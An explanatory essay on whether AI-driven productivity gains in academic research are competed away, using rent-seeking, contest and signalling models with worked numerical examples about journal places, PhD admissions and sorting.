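# Do productivity gains from AI get competed away in academic competition? Contests, signals and rising standards

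## What does it mean for a productivity gain to be competed away?

A productivity gain is competed away when everyone uses it to chase the same rewards and nobody ends up better off. The idea matters for academic research because researchers compete for rewards whose supply hardly changes, such as pages in leading journals, places in PhD programmes and grant money. AI now does a good part of the work behind a paper or an application, from searching the literature to writing code and drafting text. If it halves that work and a journal still prints the same number of papers, it is not obvious who is better off.

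Suppose 100 researchers compete for 20 places a year in a journal, and each would work up to 100 weeks for a place. A paper takes 20 weeks to write, and all the papers are equally good, so the editor in effect draws lots. A researcher who writes one paper has a one in five chance of a place, which is worth exactly the 20 weeks of work. A second paper would take another 20 weeks and add slightly less than that in expected reward, so nobody writes one. If AI cuts the work to 10 weeks a paper, each researcher at first gains 10 weeks. But a second paper now takes only 10 more weeks and nearly doubles a researcher's chance of a place, so everyone writes two. A third would not be worth the work. The editor receives 200 papers for the same 20 places, so each researcher again works 20 weeks for an expected fifth of a place, and the researchers' whole gain is gone.

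Economists call this kind of competition a contest. People spend effort or money to win a prize, and the losers do not get back what they spent. Dissipation is the share of the prize's value that the contestants together spend trying to win it. In this example, dissipation is complete both before and after AI, because the 100 researchers together spend 2,000 weeks, which is the full value of 20 places worth 100 weeks each. The editor is the gatekeeper, who decides who gets the scarce places. In other contests, the gatekeeper may be an admissions committee or a funder.

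The researchers could instead have spent the weeks they saved on improving the one paper. If the editor picks the best 20 submissions, this would have helped them no more than the second paper did, because all the papers would have improved together. Only the bar, the lowest quality that the gatekeeper accepts, would have risen. A contest is rank-based if the reward depends on how one's output compares with other people's. A technology that multiplies every contestant's output per unit of effort by the same factor is a uniform productivity gain.

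### Theft, monopoly and the rat race

Gordon Tullock set out the core of the theory in a 1967 paper on tariffs, monopolies and theft. Textbooks of the time treated a monopolist's extra profit as a transfer from customers to the owner, so society lost only from the sales that the higher price prevented. Estimates of that loss for the United States had come out below a tenth of one per cent of national output, which puzzled economists who thought monopoly a serious problem. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, explains his answer with a firm that would earn a monopoly profit of $100 if its rivals left the industry, and that can force them out for $99. If the firm does so, its accounts show a profit of one dollar, and anyone who judges the monopoly by its profits will think it nearly harmless, although securing it used $99 worth of resources.

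Theft is a simpler example. A stolen radio still works, so the theft itself only moves it from one owner to another. But thieves spend time planning, and Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, stress that many would-be thieves use up time and resources before anyone knows which of them will succeed. The loss has therefore already happened when the transfer takes place. Tullock (1971), in *The Cost of Transfers*, applied the same reasoning to government redistribution, charity, bargaining and war. Wherever a transfer is likely, people will invest in getting it or stopping it. Anne Krueger gave this behaviour its usual name, rent seeking, in 1974.

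Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, assumed that firms competing for a monopoly keep spending until the last dollar adds just one dollar to the monopoly's expected value. On that assumption, their spending uses up the whole monopoly profit. Applying the assumption to an earlier estimate for American manufacturing raised the estimated cost of monopoly from 0.1 to about 3.4 per cent of national output. Posner did not trust the result, because the earlier estimate had inferred monopoly prices from high profits, which competition to become a monopolist should have eliminated.

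Complete dissipation is a strong assumption, and Tullock came to doubt it. Hillman and Long report that he saw much less rent seeking than the sums at stake would imply. In 1980 he published a formal model in which a contestant's chance of winning rises with spending, and the modern theory of contests grew out of it. Lockard and Tullock (2001), in *Efficient Rent-Seeking*, thought total spending on a contest for wealth, privilege or prestige could be far below or far above the value of the prize, depending on how the contest works. Hillman and Long agree that it could be far below, but think it could be far above only if emotion or some other irrationality drives the contestants. The level of dissipation does not by itself determine what happens to a productivity gain. Contestants who kept half the prize before a new tool arrived may still keep half afterwards, in which case they gain nothing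 from the tool.

George Akerlof, another American economist, described a different kind of wasteful competition in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976). The wasted effort in a rat race persists because it provides useful information, which a thief's planning does not. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written when Akerlof shared the Nobel prize in economics, gives the example of a factory that uses the speed of its conveyor belt to tell abler workers from less able ones. Such indicators can also trap an economy in a bad equilibrium.

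van Boxtel (2022), in *The Rat Race Revisited*, has a version simple enough to work through by hand. A worker's payoff is the wage minus the difficulty of the task divided by the worker's skill, so a hard task costs a skilled worker less. A firm's profit is the worker's skill times the firm's size, minus the wage. The difficulty of the task adds nothing to profit. Take two firms, of sizes 12 and 10, and two workers, with skills 2 and 1, either of whom could earn 4 in self-employment.

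If everyone can see skill, the larger firm hires the abler worker for 14, just enough to stop the smaller firm from outbidding it, and sets the job's difficulty at zero. The smaller firm hires the other worker for 4. If only the workers know their own skill, an easy job at 14 would attract both of them, so the larger firm raises the difficulty to 10. That makes the job worth only 4 to the less able worker, no more than that worker already gets. The difficulty reduces the job's value to the abler worker by only 5, so the abler worker takes it but ends up with 9 instead of 14, and nobody else receives the lost 5.

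If both workers get a tool that halves the burden of any task, the firm has to double the task's difficulty to keep the less able worker out, which leaves both workers' payoffs where they were. Rat races of this sort also occur in real workplaces. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, found that large American law firms use billable hours as an indicator in deciding whom to promote, and that young lawyers work inefficiently long hours as a result.

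### Four items in the account

Contestants are only part of society, and their gain or loss is only part of the reckoning. A uniform productivity gain changes welfare through four items:

change in welfare = change in contestants' payoff + change in the value of their output to others + change in sorting value − change in the cost of evaluation

The contestants' payoff is what they win minus the effort and money they spend. If the number and value of the places stay the same, total winnings do too, so the contestants as a group are better off only if they spend less effort and money overall.

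The value of output is what a paper is worth to people other than its author, such as readers, patients, engineers and later researchers. In the pure theft case, this value is zero.

Sorting value is the benefit to society of scarce places going to the ablest people or the best work. In the example with two firms, total output is 34 (12 times 2, plus 10 times 1) if the abler worker joins the larger firm and 32 if the workers are swapped. Sorting therefore adds at most 2, while the rat race that achieves it uses up 5, so society would have been better off drawing lots. Sorting can even have no value to society when people work hard to be sorted. Stiglitz considers an assembly line on which nobody can tell one worker's output from another's, so each worker earns the group's average. Abler workers would earn more if someone identified them and grouped them together. But if output per head is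 proportional to the average ability on the line, regrouping the same people leaves total output unchanged, and the abler workers' gains come out of the other workers' wages. Applicants' hard work to be ranked is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is useful.

Some of the time that editors, referees and committees spend telling submissions apart would be worthwhile under any arrangement, so it should not all be counted as waste. Rent-seeking theory counts spending on protection against thieves as waste, but an article published by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, objects that buying locks is a sensible precaution and costs less than having the police guard every house. The same reasoning applies to refereeing. What matters here is how much evaluation time a productivity gain adds and whether the judgements get any better as a result.

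With these four items, we can distinguish at least three meanings of "the gain is competed away": contestants gain nothing, society gains nothing, or society loses. People often confuse them, but the imaginary journal shows how they differ. AI brought the editor 100 extra papers. If referees spend half a week on each, that adds 50 weeks of evaluation. The papers are equally good, so sorting value does not change. If the extra papers are of no use to anyone, society is 50 weeks worse off. If each saves its readers half a week of work, society breaks even. If each saves them two weeks, society is 150 weeks ahead. In all three cases, the researchers are exactly as well off as they were before AI.

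The two accounts can also differ in the opposite direction. If a tool wrote an equally good personal statement for every PhD applicant, with no effort on their part, applicants would save time but the committee would lose a way of telling them apart. If the statements used to be informative, some places would then go to people who would do less with them.

### Academia as a contest

Academic life comes close to the pure model because places are few and their number does not grow with the number of people who want them. Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, cites a study by David Card and Stefano DellaVigna of the five leading economics journals, which found that between the 1970s and the early 2010s yearly submissions nearly doubled, the number of articles published fell, and the acceptance rate dropped from about 15 to 6 per cent. The prize is also large. Wang cites an estimate that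 economists with three articles in those journals receive tenure at a rate 370 per cent higher than colleagues with none.

Reward also depends heavily on comparison. Nobody can measure a paper's quality the way a buyer can measure the strength of steel, and Hillman and Long, who include academia among their examples of rent seeking, point out that this leaves room for subjective judgement. Authors respond by spending time on revisions to satisfy editors and reviewers. Some of these revisions make the paper more reliable and others only make it more acceptable, but authors have the same reason to make both. Wang argues that AI intensifies this competition in PhD admissions so much that applicants may end up worse off.

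Academia differs from the pure case in equally important ways, chiefly that a researcher, unlike a thief, produces something. A paper rejected by one journal usually appears in another, where its findings are just as true, whereas a failed lobbyist's effort leaves nothing comparable behind. So even a researcher who gains nothing from writing faster may add something to the second item of the account, depending on what the additional papers contain.

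The number of places is not strictly fixed either, since anyone can start a journal. But a new journal adds room to publish much faster than it adds the attention that researchers compete for, so the contest for attention can stay as tight as ever while the number of outlets grows. Tullock's 1967 paper is an example. By his account, the *American Economic Review* and the *Southern Economic Journal* rejected it as wrong, and the *Journal of Political Economy* rejected it because its ideas were already well known. The *Western Economic Journal*, then new and rather obscure, asked him for a paper and took it at once, but he knew of no response to it at the time. Seven years later the *American Economic Review* published Krueger's paper, which in his view presented essentially the same theory, and her term caught on.

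Researchers who save time on one paper need not spend it on another. They may teach better, take on a harder problem or go home earlier. Funders and departments can make any of these more or less attractive by how they hand out rewards, so their rules partly determine how much of the gain researchers compete away.

In the general problem, a technology multiplies every contestant's output for a given effort by the same factor. The number of prizes stays fixed, and gatekeepers may raise their standards in response. How much of the gain do the contestants keep? Is the total effect positive or negative after also counting the value of their output, the quality of the sorting and the resources used in evaluation?

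## Do contestants gain when everyone becomes more productive?

A uniform productivity gain leaves the prize unchanged, so its effect on contestants depends on how much more they choose to produce. If a tool doubles hourly output and everyone produces twice as much, they work as long as before and gain nothing. They gain if they produce less than twice as much, and lose if they produce more. Their response depends on how the gatekeeper picks a winner based on their output.

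### Ratios of output

Suppose contestant i puts in effort e_i, which costs C_i(e_i), and produces output A·e_i, where A is a productivity level that all contestants share. The chance of winning a prize worth V depends on everyone's output:

payoff of i = p_i(A·e_1, …, A·e_n) · V − C_i(e_i)

Suppose also that only ratios of output matter, so that outputs of 2 and 1 give the same chances as outputs of 200 and 100. Multiplying every output by A then changes nobody's chance of winning, and A drops out:

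payoff of i = p_i(e_1, …, e_n) · V − C_i(e_i)

Each contestant faces the same choices with the same consequences as before the gain. So any equilibrium, meaning a set of efforts that no contestant would want to change alone, remains an equilibrium with the same costs and payoffs. This holds for any cost function and any number of contestants, however unequal they are.

In *The theory of contests*, Corchón describes the assumption as independence from units of measurement, so counting effort in hours or minutes makes no difference. In such a contest, a uniform productivity gain amounts to a change of units. Corchón adds that the interpretation is less clear when effort means attention or the quality of work. This is a difficulty for journals, because it is hard to say whether an editor responds to ratios of paper quality.

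The standard example is Tullock's 1980 model, which works like a raffle. Each unit of output is a ticket, and a contestant's chance of winning is his or her share of all the tickets. If a unit of output costs c and total output is Y, a contestant with output y gets V·y/Y − c·y. One more unit raises the chance of winning by (Y − y)/Y², so it is worth producing as long as V(Y − y)/Y² exceeds c. With n identical contestants, Y = ny, and setting the two sides equal gives:

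output per head = (n − 1)V / (n²c)
spending per head = (n − 1)V / n²
payoff per head = V/n − (n − 1)V/n² = V/n²

Suppose ten contestants compete for a prize of 100. If a unit of output costs 1, each produces 9 units, spends 9 and expects to win 10, and so expects to keep 1. If a tool halves the unit cost for everyone, each produces 18 units, still spends 9 and still expects to keep 1. Together they spend 90 in both cases.

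Gatekeepers differ in how strongly they reward a lead. In a more general version of the model, a contestant's tickets equal output raised to a power τ, so a high τ makes a small lead nearly decisive. With k contestants and a prize R, *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives each one's payoff as R(1/k − τ(k − 1)/k²) if τ is below k/(k − 1), and zero otherwise. Ten contestants competing for 100 therefore keep 5.5 each if τ is 0.5, 1 if it is 1, and nothing if it is 10/9 or more. The formula does not include the cost of output, so lowering that cost for everyone does not raise payoffs at any value of τ.

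### The highest output wins

In an all-pay auction, the contestant with the highest output always wins, and the losers don't get their effort back. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, analyzed this contest for identical contestants. No fixed level of spending can be an equilibrium. If everyone spent 30 in a contest for 100, anyone could win by spending 31, and if everyone spent 100, the losers would regret taking part. So contestants choose their spending at random. In the symmetric equilibrium with n contestants and a prize worth V, the probability that a contestant spends at most x is (x/V)^(1/(n−1)). Someone who spends x beats all n − 1 rivals with probability x/V, so their expected winnings are x and their expected payoff is zero, for any x between zero and V.

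With two contestants and a prize of 100, each is equally likely to spend any amount up to 100 and spends 50 on average. With ten, each spends 10 on average, but half the time spends less than 0.2. Total spending averages 100 however many contestants there are.

Multiplying all outputs by the same factor does not change their order, so whoever puts in the most still wins and everyone still expects a net payoff of zero. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay-auction with complete information*, showed that with more than two contestants the auction also has a continuum of equilibria in which identical people behave differently. The same conclusion holds in these equilibria, because the productivity gain does not change the game.

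A fixed minimum standard is an exception. Hillman and Samet show that if taking part requires a minimum outlay, contestants sometimes stay out, and occasionally nobody competes. Suppose two contestants compete for a prize of 100 and an acceptable entry costs at least 25. Each stays out a quarter of the time, so the prize goes unclaimed one time in sixteen and average total spending is 93.75. If a tool halves the cost of an acceptable entry, each stays out an eighth of the time and average total spending rises to about 98.4. The prize is won more often, but the contestants' expected net gain is still zero because their spending rises by as much as their winnings.

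### Luck on top of output

A referee's mood or the competition in a given month can matter as much as the work. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) models two workers whose output is the sum of their investment and random luck. The worker with the higher output wins.

Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. Effort e costs e²/2 and produces A·e units of output. Luck matters only through the density at zero of the difference between the two contestants' luck, which is 0.05 in this example. So when the two are level, one more unit of output raises a contestant's chance of winning by about five percentage points. An extra unit of effort therefore raises the expected prize by 100 × 0.05 × A = 5A, and its marginal cost is e, so each contestant chooses e = 5A.

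| | Productivity 1 | Productivity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 5 | 7.5 |
| Output before luck | 5 | 11.25 |
| Cost of effort | 12.5 | 28.1 |
| Chance of winning | 50% | 50% |
| Payoff | 37.5 | 21.9 |

A 50 per cent productivity gain more than doubles output but cuts each contestant's payoff by over 40 per cent. Each contestant's total is A × effort + luck. Dividing both totals by A gives effort + luck/A and doesn't change who wins, so raising A from 1 to 1.5 has the same effect on the contest as shrinking luck by a third. Effort then has more influence on who wins, so both contestants work harder, but each still has an even chance of winning.

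The result also holds in large contests. *Success functions in large contests* (Azrieli and Chambers, 2024) studies a very large population in which a fixed fraction wins. It finds that less noise means more effort, in line with earlier work by Mikhail Drugov and Dmitry Ryvkin on small tournaments. The paper's formula can be applied to a journal that accepts a fifth of its submissions. Suppose a place is worth 100, effort again costs e²/2 and each contestant's luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8. Each contestant then spends 6.1 on effort and expects to win 20. If productivity rises by half, spending rises to 13.8, and each contestant's expected net gain falls from 13.9 to 6.2. For a high enough prize, the formula gives spending above the prize itself. Contestants who expected such a loss would stay out, so past that point the formula no longer describes an equilibrium.

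Lazear and Rosen point out that an equilibrium in which both contestants choose a definite effort exists only if luck matters enough. It is guaranteed to exist if A² × V × (the steepest slope of the density of the luck difference) is smaller than the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises, which is 1 in the example with two workers. If the luck difference follows a normal distribution, that condition holds up to a productivity of about 1.6, but the equilibrium lasts until productivity has nearly doubled. By then the effort costs almost as much as the expected winnings. Beyond that point, contestants have to randomise their effort, as in the all-pay auction, and their payoff shrinks towards zero as luck becomes negligible.

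All this assumes that the tool doesn't change the size of the luck. Lazear and Rosen note that virtually all their results hold if luck multiplies output instead of adding to it, but the harm from higher productivity disappears. A tool that multiplies lucky and unlucky results by the same factor leaves the contestants' ranking and payoffs unchanged. Research involves both kinds of luck. The draw of referees raises or lowers a paper's chances however quickly its author wrote it, but a lucky hypothesis may be worth more to someone who can test it in ten settings instead of five. Contestants stand to lose more from higher productivity when more of the luck comes from refereeing.

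### Output with a ceiling

Contestants can also gain. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) argues that several familiar results of contest theory come from the ratio form and not from contests as such. It uses a different formula, in which two contestants produce outputs x and y and the first wins with probability ½ + (x − y)(c − b(x + y) + axy). The term with a captures how one contestant's lead affects the return on the other's effort. When a = 0, b = ½ and c = 1, extra output adds less and less to the chance of winning, and at an output of 1 it adds nothing. If the prize is 100 and a unit of output costs 100θ, each contestant produces 1 − θ, whatever the rival does.

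| Cost of a unit of output | Output per head | Spending per head | Payoff per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.20 | 16 | 34 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 25 | 25 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 18.75 | 31.25 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9 | 41 |

When work first becomes easier to produce, contestants end up worse off because they respond by producing much more. Further gains in ease help them, because their output is already close to a ceiling beyond which more is of little use. Some academic tasks have such a ceiling. Once a reference list is complete or the spelling is correct, there is nothing left to improve, so a tool that does these tasks with almost no effort should save researchers time permanently, provided they don't spend that time on another part of the paper on which gatekeepers still compare authors.

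### A prize that grows

Lazear and Rosen did not consider their tournaments wasteful. In their model, firms sell what the workers produce and compete for workers, so the prizes adjust until on average they equal the value of the output. Suppose each unit of output sells for 5 and the rest of the example stays the same. The best contract still has a gap of 100 between the two prizes, so effort again rises from 5 to 7.5 when productivity rises by half. But the average prize rises from 25 to 56.25, and the worker's payoff from 12.5 to 28.1. The workers choose the same effort as when they competed for a fixed prize, but now they gain from the tool because employers have more to pay out and must compete to hire them. A journal with twenty places a year, by contrast, has no more places to give when its contributors become more productive.

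A prize that grows only a little does not help contestants. Corchón's survey allows the prize to rise with total output, as might happen if a more active field attracted slightly more funding. Suppose the raffle has ten contestants and a basic prize of 100, which grows by 0.05 for every unit anyone produces. If each unit costs 1 to produce, each contestant spends about 9.5 and keeps 1 on average. If productivity doubles, the prize grows from about 105 to 110, but each contestant spends 10 and still keeps 1. Because the prize grows with output, contestants produce more, and the cost of doing so offsets the increase in the prize.

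### Free entry

So far the number of contestants has been fixed. If anyone may take part at a fixed cost F, people join the raffle as long as the payoff of V/n² covers it. Entry therefore stops at

n = √(V/F)

With a prize of 100 and a fixed cost of 1, ten people enter. Together they spend 90 on tickets and 10 on taking part. If the fixed cost falls to 0.25, twenty people enter, spending 95 on tickets and 5 on taking part. Apart from rounding to whole numbers of people, total spending always equals the prize, V, and everyone's net payoff is zero. A tool that only lowers c, the cost per unit of output, has no effect on entry, because each entrant's payoff before the fixed cost, V/n², does not depend on c. With the lower fixed cost, the gatekeeper receives twenty submissions instead of ten, each with about half as much work in it.

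Contestants who could already enter at low cost lose when the cost falls for everyone else. If a native English speaker could enter for 0.25 while everyone else paid 1, the native speaker used to keep 0.75, but that advantage disappears once the others can also enter for 0.25.

*Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) shows how misleading it is to ignore entry costs. If entry costs slightly less than a quarter of the prize, only two people compete. Their visible spending comes to half of the prize, and their entry costs use up nearly all of the other half. When four people compete, visible spending is 75 per cent of the prize, but entry costs bring the total to at least 91 per cent. A contest with few entrants and modest effort may therefore still use up almost the whole prize.

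In Corchón's version, F is the return on the best productive activity outside the contest. If that return rises from 1 to 4 and the prize is 100, the number of contestants falls from ten to five, and each of the remaining five gets 4. Contestants gain in this case because the return outside the contest has risen. Whether AI helps people who compete for academic places may therefore depend partly on how it affects the jobs they would otherwise take.

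*When Everyone Can Submit* (2026) reports a sharp rise in participation on contest platforms such as Kaggle, where people compete to solve data-science problems, and attributes it to generative AI making it easier to enter. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions the surge in research funding proposals and the possibility that AI brings the cost of effort close to zero, but leaves the modelling to future work. In the raffle, at least, a lower cost per unit of output does not reduce spending. If a unit cost 0.01 instead of 1, each of the ten contestants would produce 900 units and still spend 9.

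### Unequal gains

A tool rarely helps everyone by the same factor. In the raffle with two contestants whose unit costs are c1 and c2, each spends V·c1·c2/(c1 + c2)². As before, multiplying both costs by the same number doesn't change this spending, but changing their ratio does. Many tools help weaker contestants more than stronger ones, an effect known as levelling. Suppose the prize V is 100, the abler contestant's cost is 1 and the other's is 3. If a tool brings the second cost down to 1, each contestant's spending rises from 18.75 to 25.

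| | Costs 1 and 3 | Costs 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 37.5 | 50 |
| Abler contestant's chance | 75% | 50% |
| Abler contestant's payoff | 56.25 | 25 |
| Weaker contestant's payoff | 6.25 | 25 |

The weaker contestant gains 18.75 and the abler one loses 31.25. Both put in less effort when one is much more likely to win, and the tool removes that saving by making the contest more even. A tool that halved only the abler contestant's cost, from 1 to 0.5, would instead reduce total spending to 24.5. The abler contestant's payoff would rise from 56.25 to about 73.5, and the weaker one's would fall from 6.25 to about 2.

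Cornes and Hartley find that this saving usually disappears in a large contest. When costs per unit are constant and there are enough contestants of the most efficient type, the others drop out and the efficient ones together spend nearly as much as the prize is worth. A levelling tool can then add little to total spending, though it can bring back people who had dropped out.

Even a tool that is equally good for everyone produces unequal gains while only some people have it. Take the ten contestants with unit costs of 1 again, and let them adopt, one after another, a free tool that halves the cost. Corchón's formulas for unequal contestants give these results:

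| Contestants with the tool | Payoff of each with it | Payoff of each without it | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 90 |
| 1 | 27.7 | 0.3 | 69.8 |
| 2 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 80 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0 | 88.9 |
| 10 | 1 | – | 90 |

The first contestant to adopt the tool does extremely well. Once two have it, they hold so many tickets that buying another is no longer worthwhile for the other eight, who drop out. At every stage, a contestant without the tool would do better by getting it, but once all ten have it, they are back where they started. Early users of a new tool may therefore truthfully report large gains that will not last. Refusing the tool doesn't help, since the last contestant without it gets nothing.

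AI may also raise productivity more in some kinds of work than in others. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) models contestants who divide their effort between creative work, which draws on private expertise, and mechanical work, which does not. Its example of mechanical work in research is p-hacking, which means collecting or reanalysing data until a result looks statistically significant. In the model, AI makes only mechanical work more productive. This raises the return to mechanical work relative to creative work, so contestants have a reason to shift hours toward it even if their total effort stays the same. Whether this shift harms readers depends on the value of the extra output.

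### Contests that leave part of the prize

Contestants often keep a good deal of what they compete for, and recent theory helps explain why. In *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026), each contestant chooses how likely each possible output is, and so how much risk to take. The ordinary all-pay auction is the special case in which cost is proportional to the average intensity of work. If cost rises faster than that, the paper's equilibrium condition implies that contestants keep part of the prize, and they keep half when cost rises with the square of intensity. A tool that multiplied everyone's output by the same factor would still leave them with half, because prizes go by rank.

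Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, study contests that consist of a series of battles. Suppose two contestants play a best-of-three for a prize of 100 and each battle is a raffle. Each spends 16.4 on the first battle. The winner then needs one more victory and the loser needs two, so the winner spends 14.1 on the second battle and the discouraged loser only 4.7. If there is a third battle, each spends 25. On average, they spend 64 between them and each comes out 18 ahead. Deng and colleagues prove that contestants never use up the whole prize in a contest of this kind that can end after finitely many battles. In a tug-of-war, where the winner must get a certain number of victories ahead, spending stays well below the prize however large the required lead is.

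The researchers assume that only the ratio of efforts matters in each battle. A uniform productivity gain therefore cancels out in every battle, and so in the contest as a whole. The two contestants in the best-of-three would each keep 18 with or without it.

They also show that the discouragement fades, and spending can come arbitrarily close to the full prize, if the leader still has a reason to fight and the lead can always change hands, as it does when victory requires many wins in a row. Random events that send the contest back to the start have the same effect, and Deng and colleagues apply this idea to competition over emerging technologies. An academic career somewhat resembles a best-of-three contest, since an early paper in a leading journal makes the next grant easier to get. If new tools kept overturning such early leads, researchers who had fallen behind would have more reason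 to keep trying, and those ahead could not relax. Both would then keep less of the prize, even if each new tool helped them equally.

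## What happens to signals of ability when they become cheaper to produce?

In a pure contest, output matters only because it wins the prize. But a paper or research statement is also evidence about its author, and an admissions committee may read it only for that evidence. When AI makes such documents easier to produce, applicants may gain nothing, and the committee may learn less about them than before.

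### Why a signal has to cost the able less

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) sets out the standard theory for hiring. An employer cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be, so hiring is a gamble. But the employer can see other things about the applicant. Spence calls these indices if applicants cannot change them, as with age, and signals if applicants can change them at a cost, whether in money, time or mental strain, as with education.

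Employers base wage offers on what they believe about people with a given signal. Applicants weigh the wage against the money and effort the signal requires, and decide how much of it to acquire. Employers then find out how good their recruits are and adjust their beliefs. In equilibrium, recruits are as good as employers expected, so beliefs, wages and applicants' choices stay the same in the next round. Applicants may study because graduates earn more, without thinking of it as signalling.

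A signal can distinguish abler people only if it costs them less to produce. If it cost everyone the same, all applicants would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing. In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2, whatever their education. An amount y of education costs the first group y and the second y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a level y* and 1 to everyone else, so workers choose either no education or exactly y*. The less productive choose none if 2 − y* is below 1, and the more productive choose y* if 2 − y*/2 is above 1. Any y* between 1 and 2 meets both conditions, and employers' experience would confirm whichever one they used. Raising y* within this range makes the more productive workers worse off and doesn't affect the others.

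The same reasoning applies to researchers. Suppose able researchers are worth 100 to the market and others 60, and a unit of signal, say a page of polished work, costs an able researcher 0.5 and anyone else 1. The others would gain 40 by passing for able, so a bar of 40 units is just high enough to deter them. Able researchers send 40 units at a total cost of 20 and keep 80. They would accept a bar of up to 80 units rather than settle for 60, but they do best at 40. Economists call this outcome separating, because people of different ability send different signals. In a pooling outcome, everyone sends the same signal, so employers can only pay everyone the average.

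If a tool doubles everyone's productivity, a unit of the signal costs able people 0.25 and others 0.5. Forty units would then cost the others only 20, so they would send them to earn 100 instead of 60. The bar has to rise to 80 units before being taken for able again costs the others 40, the full difference in pay. Able people then send 80 units instead of 40, but they still spend 20 and keep 80. The productivity gain cancels out, as it does in contests where only ratios of output matter.

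### Signals that cannot grow

This assumes that the bar can rise, but some signals have a ceiling. A grade cannot go above the top mark, a personal statement has a word limit, and a letter without mistakes cannot become more correct. A ceiling can help people in a contest keep the time that a tool saves them, but when it limits a signal of ability, it can also make able people indistinguishable from everyone else.

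Suppose that 40 per cent of the researchers are able, as before, but the signal is capped at 40 units. Employers pay 60 to anyone who sends less than the full signal, and pay those who send it what they are worth on average. When productivity doubles, the full signal costs the less able 20. If all the less able sent it, the average sender would be worth 76, and a less able sender would keep only 56, less than the 60 they would get without it. So only some of them send it. When two-thirds do, the average sender is worth 80, and the less able end up with 60 whether they send it or not.

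| Cost of a unit (able / others) | Others who send the full signal | Pay of senders | Able keep | Others keep | Average kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 1 | none | 100 | 80 | 60 | 68 |
| 0.25 / 0.5 | two-thirds | 80 | 70 | 60 | 64 |
| 0.125 / 0.25 | all | 76 | 71 | 66 | 68 |
| 0 / 0 | all | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 |

Halving the cost of the signal makes able researchers worse off by 10, because they now share their reward with less able researchers for whom imitation was not worthwhile before. The less able gain nothing, because imitation costs them as much as the extra pay it brings. Researchers as a group benefit only when the signal is nearly free. Nobody spends anything on it then, but employers can no longer tell who is able.

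### When the tool helps the less able more

In the example where the signal has no ceiling, suppose a levelling tool makes the less able 1.6 times as productive and doesn't change the productivity of the able. Each unit of the signal now takes the less able 1/1.6, or 0.625, times as much effort, so the bar has to rise from 40 to 64 units to keep them out. The able's effort rises to 32, which leaves them with 68 instead of 80. The less able still get 60, because clearing the higher bar would leave them no better off, so nobody gains from the tool.

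The able always pay 40 times the ratio of their unit cost to that of the others, so their payment changes only if that ratio does. A tool that halved only the able's unit cost would cut their payment from 20 to 10, and one that made the two unit costs equal would raise it to 40, leaving them no reason to signal.

Pooling, where nobody signals, becomes attractive well before that point. With 40 per cent of researchers able, the average researcher is worth 76, so everyone would receive 76 if nobody signalled. Before levelling, able researchers did better by signalling, since they kept 80. Now they keep 68, and both groups would prefer pooling. In this example, this happens whenever the share of able researchers and the ratio of their signalling cost to the others' add up to more than one. The sum was 0.9 (0.4 + 0.5) before levelling and is now 1.2 (0.4 + 0.8).

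But no researcher can reach that outcome alone, because an able researcher who stopped signalling would look like one of the others and receive 60. Spence made the same point about his own example, in which everyone would be better off without signalling if the two groups were the same size, even though each person is acting sensibly.

Even if everyone stopped sending the signal, the agreement would not hold. An employer could offer 100 to anyone who sent 39 units. Able researchers would accept, because they would keep 80.5 instead of 76. The others would at first decline, because they would keep only 75.6. But once the able had left, those who remained would be worth only 60 to employers, so they would do better by sending 39 units too. The signal required would then rise back to 64 units, and the able would again keep 68. A group that wants to do without the signal therefore needs some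 way of forbidding it.

### When is sorting worth what it costs?

In these examples, a researcher is worth the same everywhere, so sorting has no value and signalling uses up resources only to move money from less able to more able researchers. Sorting has value if an able student gets more out of a strong department than a less able student would.

*The Theory of Assortative Matching Based on Costly Signals* (Hoppe, Moldovanu and Sela, 2009) examines when the gain from matching people by their signals exceeds the resources spent on signalling. The model covers any market in which two sides form pairs, such as students and universities. A person of ability x and a partner of quality y together produce 2xy and share it equally. Everyone sends a signal, which is pure waste, and pairs form in order of signal strength, strongest with strongest. The alternative is to form pairs at random with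 no signalling.

In this model, a given signal costs everyone the same, but the able still send more of it because a better partner is worth more to them. Spence's condition is therefore not necessary when the able have more to gain. Suppose a better place is worth 40 to the less able and 60 to the able, and each unit of the signal costs both of them 0.5. A bar of 80 units then costs 40, which keeps the less able out and leaves the able a gain of 20. So even a tool that removed every difference in cost would not necessarily end separation, as long as people could send more of the signal and it still cost something.

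With very many people on each side, signalling uses up exactly half of what the pairs produce. If one side's quality is common knowledge, as the standing of a journal or a PhD programme usually is, only the applicants signal, and the waste is half as large. Whether sorting is worth this waste depends on how widely people differ. When the two sides are equally varied and both signal, sorting beats a lottery only if the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of ability divided by its mean) exceeds 1. When only applicants signal, the threshold falls to about 0.58. The formulas of Hoppe and colleagues give the following results for the one-sided case, with the output of a lottery set at 100.

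| Spread of ability | Coefficient of variation | Output with sorting | Spent on signals | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people near the top | 0.26 | 107 | 27 | 80 |
| Every level equally common | 0.58 | 133 | 33 | 100 |
| A few far ahead of the rest | 1.00 | 200 | 50 | 150 |

In the first row, the share of people below ability x is x³, on a scale from 0 to 1. These people are similar in ability, and sorting them adds 7 to output but costs 27. The third row uses the exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, and sorting is worth far more than it costs.

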